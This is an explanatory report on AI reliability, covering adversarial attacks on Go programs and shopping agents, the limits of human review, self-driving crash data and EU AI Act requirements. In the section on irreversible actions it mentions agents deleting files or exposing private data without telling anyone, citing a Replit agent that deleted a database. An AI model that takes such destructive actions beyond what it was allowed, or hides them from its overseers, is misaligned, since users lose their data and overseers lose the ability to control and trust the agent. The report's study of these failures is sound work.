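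Most of the effective new attacks were variations on the ring. The defended programs had to learn to avoid each version almost from scratch, whereas a person who has learned to avoid one can easily avoid the others.

The defences did make attacks harder. The program that had trained through nine rounds lost only 42 per cent of games when it explored 65,536 positions per move. Another new attacker beat it in 81 per cent of games when the program explored 512 positions per move, but in only 4 per cent when it explored 4,096. But the new attackers against the first two defences needed between 5 and 26 per cent of the computing power used to train the program they beat. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing power, which is another reason not to judge a defence by its results against the attack it trained on.

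These results are strong evidence against the idea that enough capability automatically brings robustness. They also fit Marcus's view that strange failures reveal missing understanding, since KataGo seems to lack a concept that beginners quickly learn. But the concept is narrow, and KataGo may have failed to learn it partly because it played only against itself. Language models learn from far more varied material, so the Go results can't show how vulnerable they are.

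### Larger models and more reasoning time

Tseng and colleagues note that language models also fail badly against deliberate attacks. Size seems to help somewhat. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) measured how much hostile change to a prompt each of 21 pretrained models could withstand. Models that couldn't do the task well to begin with had almost no resistance. Among the rest, resistance generally rose with the model's capacity, but one model with 1.3 billion parameters was less resistant than one from the same family with 590 million. All of these models are tiny by current standards, so this is weak evidence about the ones companies now sell.

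An agent that buys for a customer has to resist online shops' efforts to promote some products over others. These efforts fall between accidental changes to the agent's inputs and deliberate attacks. Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026), in *CAVEAT*, tested current models by building nine imitation marketplaces and giving agents requests with exactly one best product. Agents from five model families bought the best product 78.6 per cent of the time with ordinary sales techniques switched off, but only 17.3 per cent of the time with sponsored listings, delayed prices and similar techniques switched on.

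Newer and larger models resisted sales techniques better. In the general shop, with the techniques on and little reasoning, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 never bought the best product. GPT-5.5 bought it 12 per cent of the time, GPT-5.6-Sol 52 per cent, and the two smaller versions of GPT-5.6 12 per cent and zero. More reasoning raised GPT-5.6-Sol's rate to 90 per cent. Medium reasoning raised GPT-5.5's rate to about 50 per cent, and high reasoning raised it no further.

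Capability and reasoning time, which seemed to bring robustness in these results, did not protect GPT-5.6-Sol when Li and colleagues enlarged the shop to 2,112 products. With high reasoning, the model bought the best product 90 per cent of the time without the sales techniques, but never with them. In all 50 attempts with the techniques, it stopped on the first of 88 pages and bought a product that was acceptable but not the best.

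The agent's success rate in the large shop rose from zero to 80 per cent when it had to follow a set procedure, establishing the customer's requirements before browsing and checking its choice before paying. The model was already capable of making the right choice, which supports the Princeton researchers' case for working on reliability separately from capability. With the same procedure, a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, reached only 4 per cent on an easier set of tasks. An agent apparently needs both a good procedure and enough capability to follow it.

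### When a robustness score adds separate evidence

If a robustness score rises whenever models become more capable, a developer can improve it without working on robustness. *Safetywashing* (2024) looked for this problem in AI safety benchmarks more broadly. Across dozens of models, many benchmarks correlated highly with general capability and with the computing power used in training. The paper calls presenting such capability gains as safety progress "safetywashing", and recommends that safety research focus on goals that measurements can distinguish from capability.

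A robustness score that capability already predicts adds little separate evidence. On the altered Toolathlon tasks, for example, models' original scores explain about 95 per cent of the variation in their altered scores. A company that reported a higher altered score for its new model would mostly be repeating that the model was more capable. It would be more informative to report effective robustness, which measures how far a model scores above or below what its capability predicts.

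A predictable score can still matter to customers, who need to know how often a product will fail on their own inputs, whatever the cause. They also benefit if that failure rate falls every time developers improve their models. But most buyers are choosing between models of similar capability, and a close correlation across weak and strong models together can hide large differences between similar ones. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are one point apart on the capability index that Xu and colleagues used, but on APEX-Agents one lost 4 per cent of its score and the other lost 47 per cent.

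## How far a human supervisor can make up for an unreliable system

A company whose agent isn't reliable enough can pay someone to check its work. If the agent gets 10 per cent of tasks wrong and the reviewer catches 80 per cent of the errors, 2 per cent of tasks still end up wrong. That may be fine for draft emails, but the Princeton researchers would accept at most 0.1 per cent in high-stakes autonomous work. To reach that, the reviewer would have to catch 99 of every 100 errors.

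In general, if a system's error rate is *e* and the reviewer catches a share *c* of the errors, a share *e* × (1 − *c*) of tasks stay wrong. Working backwards gives the catch rate a company needs:

| System's error rate | Catch rate for 99% correct | Catch rate for 99.9% correct | Catch rate for 99.99% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 2% | 50% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 1% | no review needed | 90% | 99% |
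| 0.1% | no review needed | no review needed | 90% |

A reviewer who catches nine errors in ten cuts the error rate tenfold, which adds one nine of reliability whatever the system's original error rate. A second reviewer usually adds less, because people tend to miss the same plausible-looking mistakes. If an agent gets 10 per cent of its tasks wrong and one in ten of those errors looks right to everybody, 1 per cent of its tasks will stay wrong no matter how many people check them.

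Reviewers can also introduce errors. If a reviewer wrongly "corrected" 1 per cent of the good work, the final error rate would rise from 2 per cent to 2.9 per cent.

### When review is worth its cost

Review pays when checking plus the expected cost of repairs is cheaper than doing the work by hand:

*V* + *e* × *R* < *H*

where *V* is the cost of checking one result, *R* is the cost of repairing a bad one and *H* is the cost of doing the task by hand. Suppose a programmer needs 60 minutes to write a piece of code, 10 minutes to check an assistant's version and 30 minutes to repair a faulty one. With a 10 per cent error rate, the assisted version takes 13 minutes on average. Even if every faulty version were useless and the programmer had to start again, the assistant would save time as long as it failed less than 83 per cent of the time.

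Coding assistants spread so quickly despite their mistakes probably because programmers can often check code by running it, can go back to the previous version, and usually know enough to have written it themselves. A patient who asks a chatbot about a rash has none of these advantages.

The formula assumes that the reviewer catches everything. Each missed error costs some amount *L*, which adds *e* × (1 − *c*) × *L* to the bill. If the programmer catches 80 per cent of errors, the assistant saves time only while a missed error costs less than about 40 hours of work. A broken button on an internal website costs much less than that, and a leak of customer data can cost far more. (People make mistakes by hand too. If 1 per cent of the programmer's own code had an equally costly bug, the break-even point would rise to about 79 hours.)

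### Actions that nobody can undo

This argument fails for irreversible actions, because they can't be repaired. They also have to be reviewed before they happen. A programmer can check an assistant's code after it is finished, but reviewing a payment after it has gone out can't prevent the loss. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that agents can also make private data public or delete files without telling anyone, as the Replit agent did with a database.

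The obvious remedy, having a person approve each action in advance, takes a lot of time. If an agent takes 50 actions to complete a task and each approval takes 20 seconds, the person spends about 17 minutes per task, nearly all of it on harmless steps. Users who face a stream of approval requests also stop paying close attention, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue".

Two recommended ways to ask for fewer approvals are batch review and action gating. In batch review, which suits reversible changes, the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then shows all the changes together. With action gating, which suits irreversible changes, it stops for explicit verification before a consequential step. A company that wants to use both has to identify the irreversible actions in advance, and may find it easier to make more actions reversible.

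Engineers faced the same problem long before AI agents. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, advised shutting an industrial process down automatically whenever that was simple and cheap. An aircraft in flight can't be shut down, so a person or an automatic system has to stabilise it. If a failure develops within seconds, a person can't respond in time, so the response has to be automatic and reliable. Bainbridge thought nobody should build a process if such a response was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

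### Why people who watch machines miss failures

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote mainly about people controlling industrial plants. The central irony in her paper "Ironies of Automation" is that designers automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, then rely on the same operator to handle whatever they couldn't automate.

Bainbridge gave several reasons to expect operators to monitor automatic systems badly. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making them write down the readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.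 Many language models don't, since their wrong answers often read as fluently as their right ones.

Operators can gradually lose their manual skills. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. Someone who has spent years watching the automatic controls may have become a novice again, yet they would usually have to take over when something has gone wrong. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would never acquire those skills.

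Operators also need to know what the process has been doing. Those who ran plants manually sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. When an alarm calls operators to an automated plant, they have to act without that knowledge.

Bainbridge's last difficulty is that a company often installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to judge whether those decisions are right. She called this "an impossible task". The problem will grow as AI models improve. A junior lawyer can check an agent's spelling and citations, but may not be able to tell whether a legal strategy that no colleague would have thought of is brilliant or wrong.

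Not all of the research on people monitoring automated systems applies to reviewing AI output. People watching for rare signals can stay attentive for only about half an hour, but someone reading draft contracts has plenty to look at and can take a break. The finding that people lose skills when a machine takes over their work applies better, because a lawyer who only reviews drafts gets less practice at writing them. Reviewers can also trust a machine too little. In one study cited in Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation", people with a computer aid performed worse than people without one, because they still made every decision themselves and also had to check the computer.

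### Automation bias and the habits of reviewers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. It differs from fatigue because even a fully alert person can defer to the system. A related effect, anchoring, makes people more likely to agree with a suggestion if they see it before forming their own view, and most AI products show the suggestion first.

Reviewers of AI output also use shortcuts that feel like checking. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that an answer was accurate. Experienced developers supervising coding agents trusted the agent's plan to show what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. The second shortcut is reasonable when the tests are thorough, but when the same agent wrote both the code and the tests, both can contain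 the same misunderstanding of the request.

Mitchell and Ghosh, of the AI company Hugging Face, and Passi, of the research institute Data & Society, extend Bainbridge's argument. They claim that "oversight degrades the overseer" because supervising agents wears down the attention, judgement and knowledge that supervision requires. They also warn of a possible feedback loop, though they don't document a case of it. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, training will make the agents' output more confident and easier to skim.

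This evidence shows much more clearly that the effects exist than how large they are. Some of it is developers' own accounts of how hard it is to stay attentive. A brain-recording study found weaker connectivity in people who used language models to write essays, but writing an essay with help is a different activity from checking one. None of this shows how far a reviewer's catch rate falls after six months of supervising an agent, which a company would need to know.

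Mitchell and colleagues give two reasons why people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines and autocomplete. A search engine only returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. Agents are also changing too quickly for people to learn their weaknesses. This seems right for someone supervising a general agent through constant updates, but less convincing for a clerk who checks the same kind of invoice every day and sees which errors come back.

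How much a fall in attention matters depends on how much the system improves at the same time. Suppose an agent's error rate drops from 10 to 4 per cent, and its reviewer, seeing fewer mistakes, now catches 50 per cent of them instead of 80. The final error rate is still 2 per cent. If the catch rate falls to 40 per cent, the final rate rises to 2.4. But once the agent errs on fewer than 2 per cent of tasks, even a reviewer who approves everything will let through fewer mistakes than before. However much the agent improves, the company still loses a person who might have stopped a rare disaster, and that loss hardly affects the average error rate.

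### What it costs to keep reviewers alert

Many of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose deliberately slow checking. One is to have reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's, which prevents anchoring. For a yes-or-no decision on a refund, this might add a minute. For a contract or a computer program, forming an independent view can take most of the time needed to do the work. If this raised the programmer's checking time from 10 minutes to 40, the average saving from the assistant, before counting missed errors, would drop from about 48 minutes to 18. Companies therefore have a financial reason to skip the checks that work best.

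Other remedies cost less per task. A company can rotate people between jobs, have them do some of the work without AI, or choose reviewers who don't benefit when the output is approved. It can also look for warning signs, such as a reviewer who spends steadily less time on each decision while approving as many as ever. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the data for other purposes.

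Planting known errors in the agent's output directly measures the reviewer's catch rate. A short test can rule out a poor reviewer, since someone who catches 14 planted errors in a row has shown with 95 per cent confidence that they catch more than 80 per cent of errors of that kind. Showing a catch rate above 99 per cent with the same confidence takes 299 planted errors without a miss. If the company plants one error in every 100 items, the reviewer has to check 29,900 items.

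Bainbridge warned against a similar idea, artificially increasing the rate of computer failures to keep operators awake, because the operators would stop trusting the system. This objection is weaker for today's agents, because they already fail several per cent of the time and a reviewer who becomes more suspicious of them has not been misled. It would be more serious for a system that almost never fails, because most of the errors a reviewer saw would be fake.

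### How many companies let agents act without review

In July and August 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat asked companies whether they let agents change live systems based on automated tests alone, without human approval. Plumb (2026) reports in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* that among organisations using autonomous agents, the share that already did so or planned to within a year fell from 75 per cent in July to 56 per cent in August. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20 to 42 per cent.

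The August figure of 56 per cent combines the 32 per cent of organisations that already allowed some unreviewed changes with the 24 per cent that were building towards it. The first group allowed them only for specific low-risk agents or changes, so the survey isn't evidence that these organisations had removed human review from their most important systems.

The fall in a single month is hard to interpret. VentureBeat surveyed separate, self-selected groups of its readers and panel members, so the results can't show that any particular company changed its mind. Only 140 people answered in August. The share fell from 88 to 61 per cent even among people with the final say on buying AI, so the fall isn't explained by the fact that they made up 53 per cent of the August group, compared with 44 per cent in July. But the two groups could have differed in other ways, such as the size of their companies.

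Without a human reviewer, companies would have to rely on tests. Of the organisations that tested their AI before release, 61 per cent said that in the past year at least one agent or AI feature had passed and then failed in front of customers. The figure counts organisations rather than releases, so a company with one bad release in a thousand counts the same as one with ten in twenty. Still, it suggests many companies have a recent reason to keep a person involved. When VentureBeat asked which area of reliability spending would grow most, human review was the most common answer, at 30 per cent.

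### Cars that need watching and cars that don't

Driving provides much better data, because American companies have to report crashes and the police keep records of how often people crash. SAE International, an engineering body, grades driving automation in levels, which differ mainly in what they require of a person:

| Level | What the person must do | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Watch the road constantly and be ready to take over | Widely on sale, for example Ford's BlueCruise |
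| 3 | Sit in the driver's seat and take over when the car asks | Very rare |
| 4 | Nothing, as long as the car stays within set conditions | Waymo's driverless taxis |
| 5 | Nothing, under any conditions | Doesn't exist yet |

Level 2 gives the driver the job that Bainbridge thought people did worst. Monotonous supervision can exhaust drivers' attention, and many trust the system too much, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a report from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body that insurers fund. Level 3 lets the driver stop watching, but they may have to take over at short notice. The plant operators Bainbridge described wanted at least a quarter of an hour to get a feel for the process, while a car at 60 miles per hour travels about 270 metres in ten seconds.

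Level 4 removes the supervisor from the car, so the system must meet the full reliability standard by itself, at least from moment to moment. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project in 2009, runs the largest such US service for which detailed mileage is public.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, whoever was at fault:

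| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85 to 99% |

(The intervals follow from the number of Waymo crashes behind each rate, which is 183, 80 and 3, treating the human benchmark as exact. They cover chance only, not errors in the benchmark.)

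People don't report about a third of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate in its benchmark to compensate. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. Waymo also gives more weight to human crashes in the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since busy streets are more dangerous. The other two benchmarks aren't corrected for unreported crashes, which if anything makes human drivers look safer than they are.

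The human benchmark for Waymo's crash rate includes drunk drivers and old cars, because it measures how people actually drive. Waymo could therefore beat it without being safer than a sober driver in a new car. An insurance study by the reinsurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, examined the effect of old cars over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than all human-driven vehicles, and 90 per cent fewer than recent models alone. Waymo has no equivalent crash-rate comparison with sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

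Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had about 404, and 88 front-to-rear crashes, against an expected 169. A car can do much more to avoid pulling out in front of someone than to avoid being hit from behind. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the IIHS study, found that Waymo's driverless cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40 per cent less often.

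Driverless-car companies have had to report scrapes that no ordinary driver would mention to the police. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the account of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. Of 736 crashes between 2021 and 2024 that involved Level 4 cars from any company, only 22 per cent met this standard. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports a rate of 1.28 per million miles, which is 68 per cent lower than the 4.06 for human drivers. Allowing only for chance variation in Waymo's crash count, the 95 per cent confidence interval for this reduction is about 60 to 76 per cent.

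The judgements were subjective, but small errors in them wouldn't change the conclusion. The researchers would need to have wrongly dismissed about 139 driverless Waymo crashes for Waymo's rate to equal the human one. They also found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. But the two analyses aren't fully independent, because both rely on Waymo's mileage and on crash reports that companies file themselves.

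The results differ much more within individual cities. In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues found 35 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes, while Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes. The two figures cover different years and kinds of crash, but the choice of benchmark also matters. Waymo's human benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, over three times the figure for Phoenix, while its own cars have similar rates in the two cities. A city's percentage therefore depends heavily on how often its human drivers crash. In Austin the IIHS rate was 4 per cent higher than the human one, but that result covers only about 555,000 miles, according to Collision Repair Mag. At the average rate, human drivers would have had about two crashes over that distance.

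Waymo's cars haven't driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of deaths alone, so Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries. This combined category has only three Waymo crashes, and it depends on police reports that Waymo can't always obtain. A few more cases would noticeably change the 95 per cent figure but wouldn't bring it near zero.

### What Tesla's robotaxis show about supervision

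Tesla sells a Level 2 system that a driver has to supervise, and it also runs a taxi service in Austin. The service began in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a human safety monitor inside, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Its early crashes therefore happened despite human supervision.

Those 14 crashes came in roughly 800,000 miles, which Fortune (2026) calculates as one every 57,000 miles. How this compares with human drivers depends on the benchmark. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) points out that the rate is four times that of Tesla's human customers, who have one minor collision every 229,000 miles by the company's own figure. It is nearly nine times the national average of one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles. That average leaves out unreported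 crashes, and Electrek estimates that including them brings the human figure to about one every 200,000 miles.

Even this correction may not be enough, because minor bumps could still make up a larger share of Tesla's count than of the human one. If only 22 per cent of the 14 crashes were serious enough for a normal driver to report, as in the IIHS sample, Tesla's taxis would have had about one such crash every 260,000 miles, compared with one every 246,000 for human drivers in the IIHS study. The true share is probably higher than 22 per cent, because a rule change in June 2025 removed many trivial incidents from the reports. So the taxis could be about as safe as human drivers or several times worse.

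Tesla could settle much of this by publishing more data. The mileage is extrapolated from a company chart, which gave about 700,000 miles by November in one reading and 500,000 in another. EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) explains that Tesla also withholds the crash descriptions that other operators provide, so outsiders can't tell whether a car hit a fixed object or was hit by a bus while standing still. It also reports that Tesla was already removing the safety monitors in February 2026.

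Tesla's customer system is harder still to judge, because its crash rate measures the software and the driver together. A low rate could mean that the software is good or that attentive drivers are preventing crashes it would have caused, and the rate wouldn't show what would happen if drivers stopped watching. Drivers also choose when to turn the system on, so its miles may be easier than average.

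Comparing Waymo with Tesla can't isolate the effect of supervision, since the companies use different cars, sensors and software. But Waymo's record shows that a system can be much safer than human drivers without anyone watching it continuously, and Tesla's early taxi record shows that putting a person in the car doesn't guarantee that level of safety.

### Remote helpers and restricted areas

In an unusual situation, a Waymo car can contact a remote worker for more information about its surroundings. Waymo says this help is part of why it has been able to expand safely, and that an outside audit found its remote assistance in line with good industry practice. Crash rates don't show how often the cars use this help, so they measure the safety of the whole service, not of the software alone. Teoh and colleagues note that federal crash data don't separate this kind of advice from remote control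 of the steering and brakes.

Having a helper respond when the car requests help avoids many of the problems Bainbridge described, because the helper doesn't have to watch for a rare failure. Unlike an aircraft, the car can often stop while it waits. Stopping can also be dangerous, and Waymo's figures include cases where another vehicle hits a stopped car. The helper's skills can still fade, but answering questions from a whole fleet provides more practice than sitting in one car that rarely fails.

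Waymo also limits its cars to urban roads that it has already mapped, a constraint that analysts have pointed out, according to Quartz (2026). The crash comparisons leave out motorways, and the cities in the data get no significant snow. These limits make the cars less capable than a human driver, who can drive anywhere, and they are one reason the figures are weak evidence about safety on roads elsewhere. They also make reliability much easier to achieve and check, because the cars drive on the same streets week after week.

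A business could run an AI agent in the same way, by giving it a narrow job and having it pass difficult cases to a person. Stopping is usually easier for the agent than for a car, since a refund can wait an hour, but recognising the difficult cases is hard. Suppose an agent gets 10 per cent of its tasks wrong and passes on the 20 per cent it is least confident about. If its confidence is a perfect guide, it passes on every task it would have got wrong. If its confidence is no better than chance, it passes on only a fifth of them, and 8 per cent of all tasks go wrong without a person checking them. In the Princeton tests on GAIA, the most accurate agent's confidence was only slightly better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

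## What laws and technical standards require of deployed AI

No general AI law sets a numerical reliability requirement for products. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires an "appropriate" level of reliability and leaves the developer to justify it. Specific figures appear only in rules and approvals for particular uses, such as automated driving or screening for eye disease.

The Act's reliability duties cover only high-risk systems. A system is high-risk because of its use, for example in hiring, education or law enforcement, or because it is a safety component of a product such as a lift or a medical scanner. An invoice processor or an airline's refund agent would normally not be high-risk, even if it failed often.

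### Article 15 clause by clause

Article 15(1) requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and consistent performance throughout the system's life (European Commission, *Article 15*). *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) explains that accuracy here covers how well a system does its intended job, not just its share of right answers. It gives the example of a skin cancer app with a claimed accuracy of 99.8 per cent. If two people in 1,000 have melanoma, an app that tells everyone they are healthy is also right 99.8 per cent of the time but finds no cancers. The provider (the Act's word for the company that develops a system and puts it on the market) has to choose a measure that suits the job and defend the choice.

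The appropriate level of performance depends on the system's purpose and on the generally acknowledged state of the art, according to *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026). So the standard can rise over time. If rival systems halve their errors, a level that was appropriate last year may no longer be enough.

Paragraph 2 requires the Commission, not the provider, to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness. In April 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues were still unsure whether anyone was developing them.

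Under paragraph 3, the provider must declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Buyers therefore get an accuracy figure, but the provider chooses which one. Article 13 also requires the instructions to state the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested.

Paragraph 4, on robustness, requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those caused by its contact with people or other systems. The provider may achieve this with backups or fail-safe plans, which is close to what the Princeton researchers mean by bounded severity. Systems that keep learning in use must avoid feedback loops. For example, if a system predicts where crimes will happen, a police department may send more officers to one district, where they record more crime, which then seems to confirm the prediction.

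Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act covers deliberate attacks, listing poisoned training data, tampered components, adversarial examples and attempts to extract confidential information. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) analyses the Act's robustness and cybersecurity requirements together because accidents and attacks can both disrupt a system's performance. A system that meets certain conditions under the EU's separate cybersecurity law for digital products counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. This rule was already in that law, and a 2026 amendment repeated it in the AI Act to make it easier to find.

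Tamponi and colleagues call the robustness provisions vague because they set objectives without metrics or thresholds. A checklist in Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* includes yes-or-no questions such as whether the provider has documented the error rates and completed robustness test reports. A mediocre system could get a yes on both if it were well documented. The provider would still have to argue that the system's accuracy and robustness were appropriate, but in most cases the provider also assesses compliance before the product goes on sale.

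### Whether human oversight lowers the robustness duty

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, these people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems in addition to robustness. Oversight aims to reduce risks, "in particular where such risks persist despite the application of other requirements", and those requirements include the robustness rules in Article 15. A provider therefore can't release a fragile system and cite a human reviewer as its robustness measure.

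But human review can still lower the standard indirectly, in two ways. First, accuracy only has to be "appropriate" to the system's purpose, and a lower accuracy may be appropriate for sorting job applications for a recruiter to read than for rejecting applicants automatically. Second, Article 6 exempts some systems that would otherwise be high-risk, including certain ones that only flag departures from past human decisions for a person to review. For example, a program that marks exams is high-risk, but one that points out where a teacher's marks differ from that teacher's usual pattern may be exempt. Articles 14 and 15 don't apply to exempt systems. The provider itself judges whether its system is exempt and has to document that judgement.

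Article 14 sets only one numerical requirement. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. The Act doesn't require providers to measure how many errors reviewers catch. This is a serious gap because people are poor at monitoring machines. A company could train its staff about automation bias, install a stop button and still have reviewers who miss half of the mistakes.

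### Postponed dates and unfinished standards

Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the starting date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and law enforcement, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems on the market before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A developer who launches a high-risk system today must therefore satisfy existing product and liability law, but not Article 15.

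The Omnibus gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Under the Act, harmonised standards are meant to turn the legal requirements into technical specifications. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they are voluntary, but a provider that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities have to prove that the product breaks the law.

European standards bodies were supposed to finish their AI standards by August 2025 but expected the work to run into 2026, Euronews (2025) reported. In October 2025, they agreed to let AI standards skip the final vote after a positive public consultation. If a standard skips the vote, comments from the consultation have to wait for its next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

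Only one of the main standards, EN 18286 on quality management, is ready. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it the first standard in support of the AI Act, and according to Digital Policy Alert it has applied since 14 October 2026. Accuracy and robustness were to share a standard but became separate projects in August. DIN, the German standards body, gives 4 August as the start date for both, and its entry for robustness is titled *AI trustworthiness framework*. The table also draws on Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) for human oversight and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* for cybersecurity.

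| Subject | Standard | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | In use since October 2026 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development in July 2026 |
| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | New project since August 2026 |
| Robustness | prEN 18229-5 | New project since August 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft reached consultation in May 2026; publication planned for January 2027 |

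None of these has so far set a minimum success rate for providers. EN 18286 covers how a provider organises its work, so a company can follow it and still sell a system that fails often. The accuracy standard will contain terminology, requirements and guidance for every sector, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. It is therefore unlikely to set a single rate. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also expect procedural standards, because standards committees usually avoid hard value judgements and experts don't agree on acceptable error rates.

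The committees will still influence those judgements, for instance by deciding which tests count as good evidence. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness about how the committees work (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Copyright also restricts access to finished standards, so people affected by a system may have to pay to read the tests it passed.

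### Standards for neural networks, cars and aircraft

The ISO/IEC 24029 series describes how to assess the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 gives background on existing methods, and Part 2 explains how to choose and apply formal methods. With formal methods, an engineer might prove that a loan-scoring network's decision never changes when the applicant's income changes by up to €50 and everything else stays fixed. Part 3, on statistical methods, was still a draft in February 2026, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3* (2026).

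The series helps a developer measure robustness, but someone else has to decide whether €50 is the right range and how many failures are acceptable. Tamponi and colleagues consider Part 1 highly generic and doubt that one more part could cover the variety of real uses.

Road vehicles have more specific standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards from faulty electronics, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts this approach to AI. Under it, engineers work from safety requirements through training data and testing to monitoring on the road, and assemble the results into an argument that the AI is safe enough.

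Under Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, manufacturers define their own acceptance criteria, but the regulation gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as an example. Showing with 95 per cent confidence, through driving alone, that vehicles meet this rate would take about 30 million hours without a death, or about 34 years for 100 cars running day and night.

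The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, groups AI by how much authority it has. Its 2024 guidance covers Level 1 systems, which assist a person, and Level 2 systems, which work in a team with one, but not Level 3 systems, which act with much greater independence. The guidance keeps aviation's limits on dangerous failures but changes the evidence developers need. They can't trace a neural network's behaviour to written instructions, so they have to show that the training data cover the intended operating conditions and that the trained network behaves as expected within them.

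The AI Act applies to cars and aircraft mostly indirectly. Under the Omnibus, lawmakers are to add requirements matching Articles 8 to 15 to each sector's own rules. This probably suits both industries, since their regulators already know which failures cause deaths.

### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument that a product is acceptably safe in a stated setting. It divides one overall claim into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case but does not set a pass mark for performance.

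Suppose an airline wants to show that its agent can safely pay refunds of up to €200 without review. Its safety case might contain these claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds are rare | 2,995 varied trials without an error | The supplier replaces the underlying model |
| A wrong refund costs little | The payment system rejects anything above €200 | The agent repeats a small mistake thousands of times |
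| The agent sticks to refunds | In tests, it passed all other requests to staff | Customers make a kind of request that nobody tested |
| The airline would notice a decline | Staff check 100 random refunds a week | Staff approve refunds without reading them |

If the trial requests resemble real ones, the trials show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one refund in 1,000 goes wrong. If the error rate rose to 1 per cent, the 100 refunds sampled for the weekly check would include an error in only 63 per cent of weeks, and staff would still have to spot it.

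A safety case can combine statistics with design features such as the payment limit, which holds even if the agent behaves in a way nobody predicted. A safety case also makes its assumptions explicit, so a critic can challenge a specific claim instead of arguing about whether the agent is "reliable". The claims apply only to the stated setting, so the airline would need a new argument if it let the same agent change bookings.

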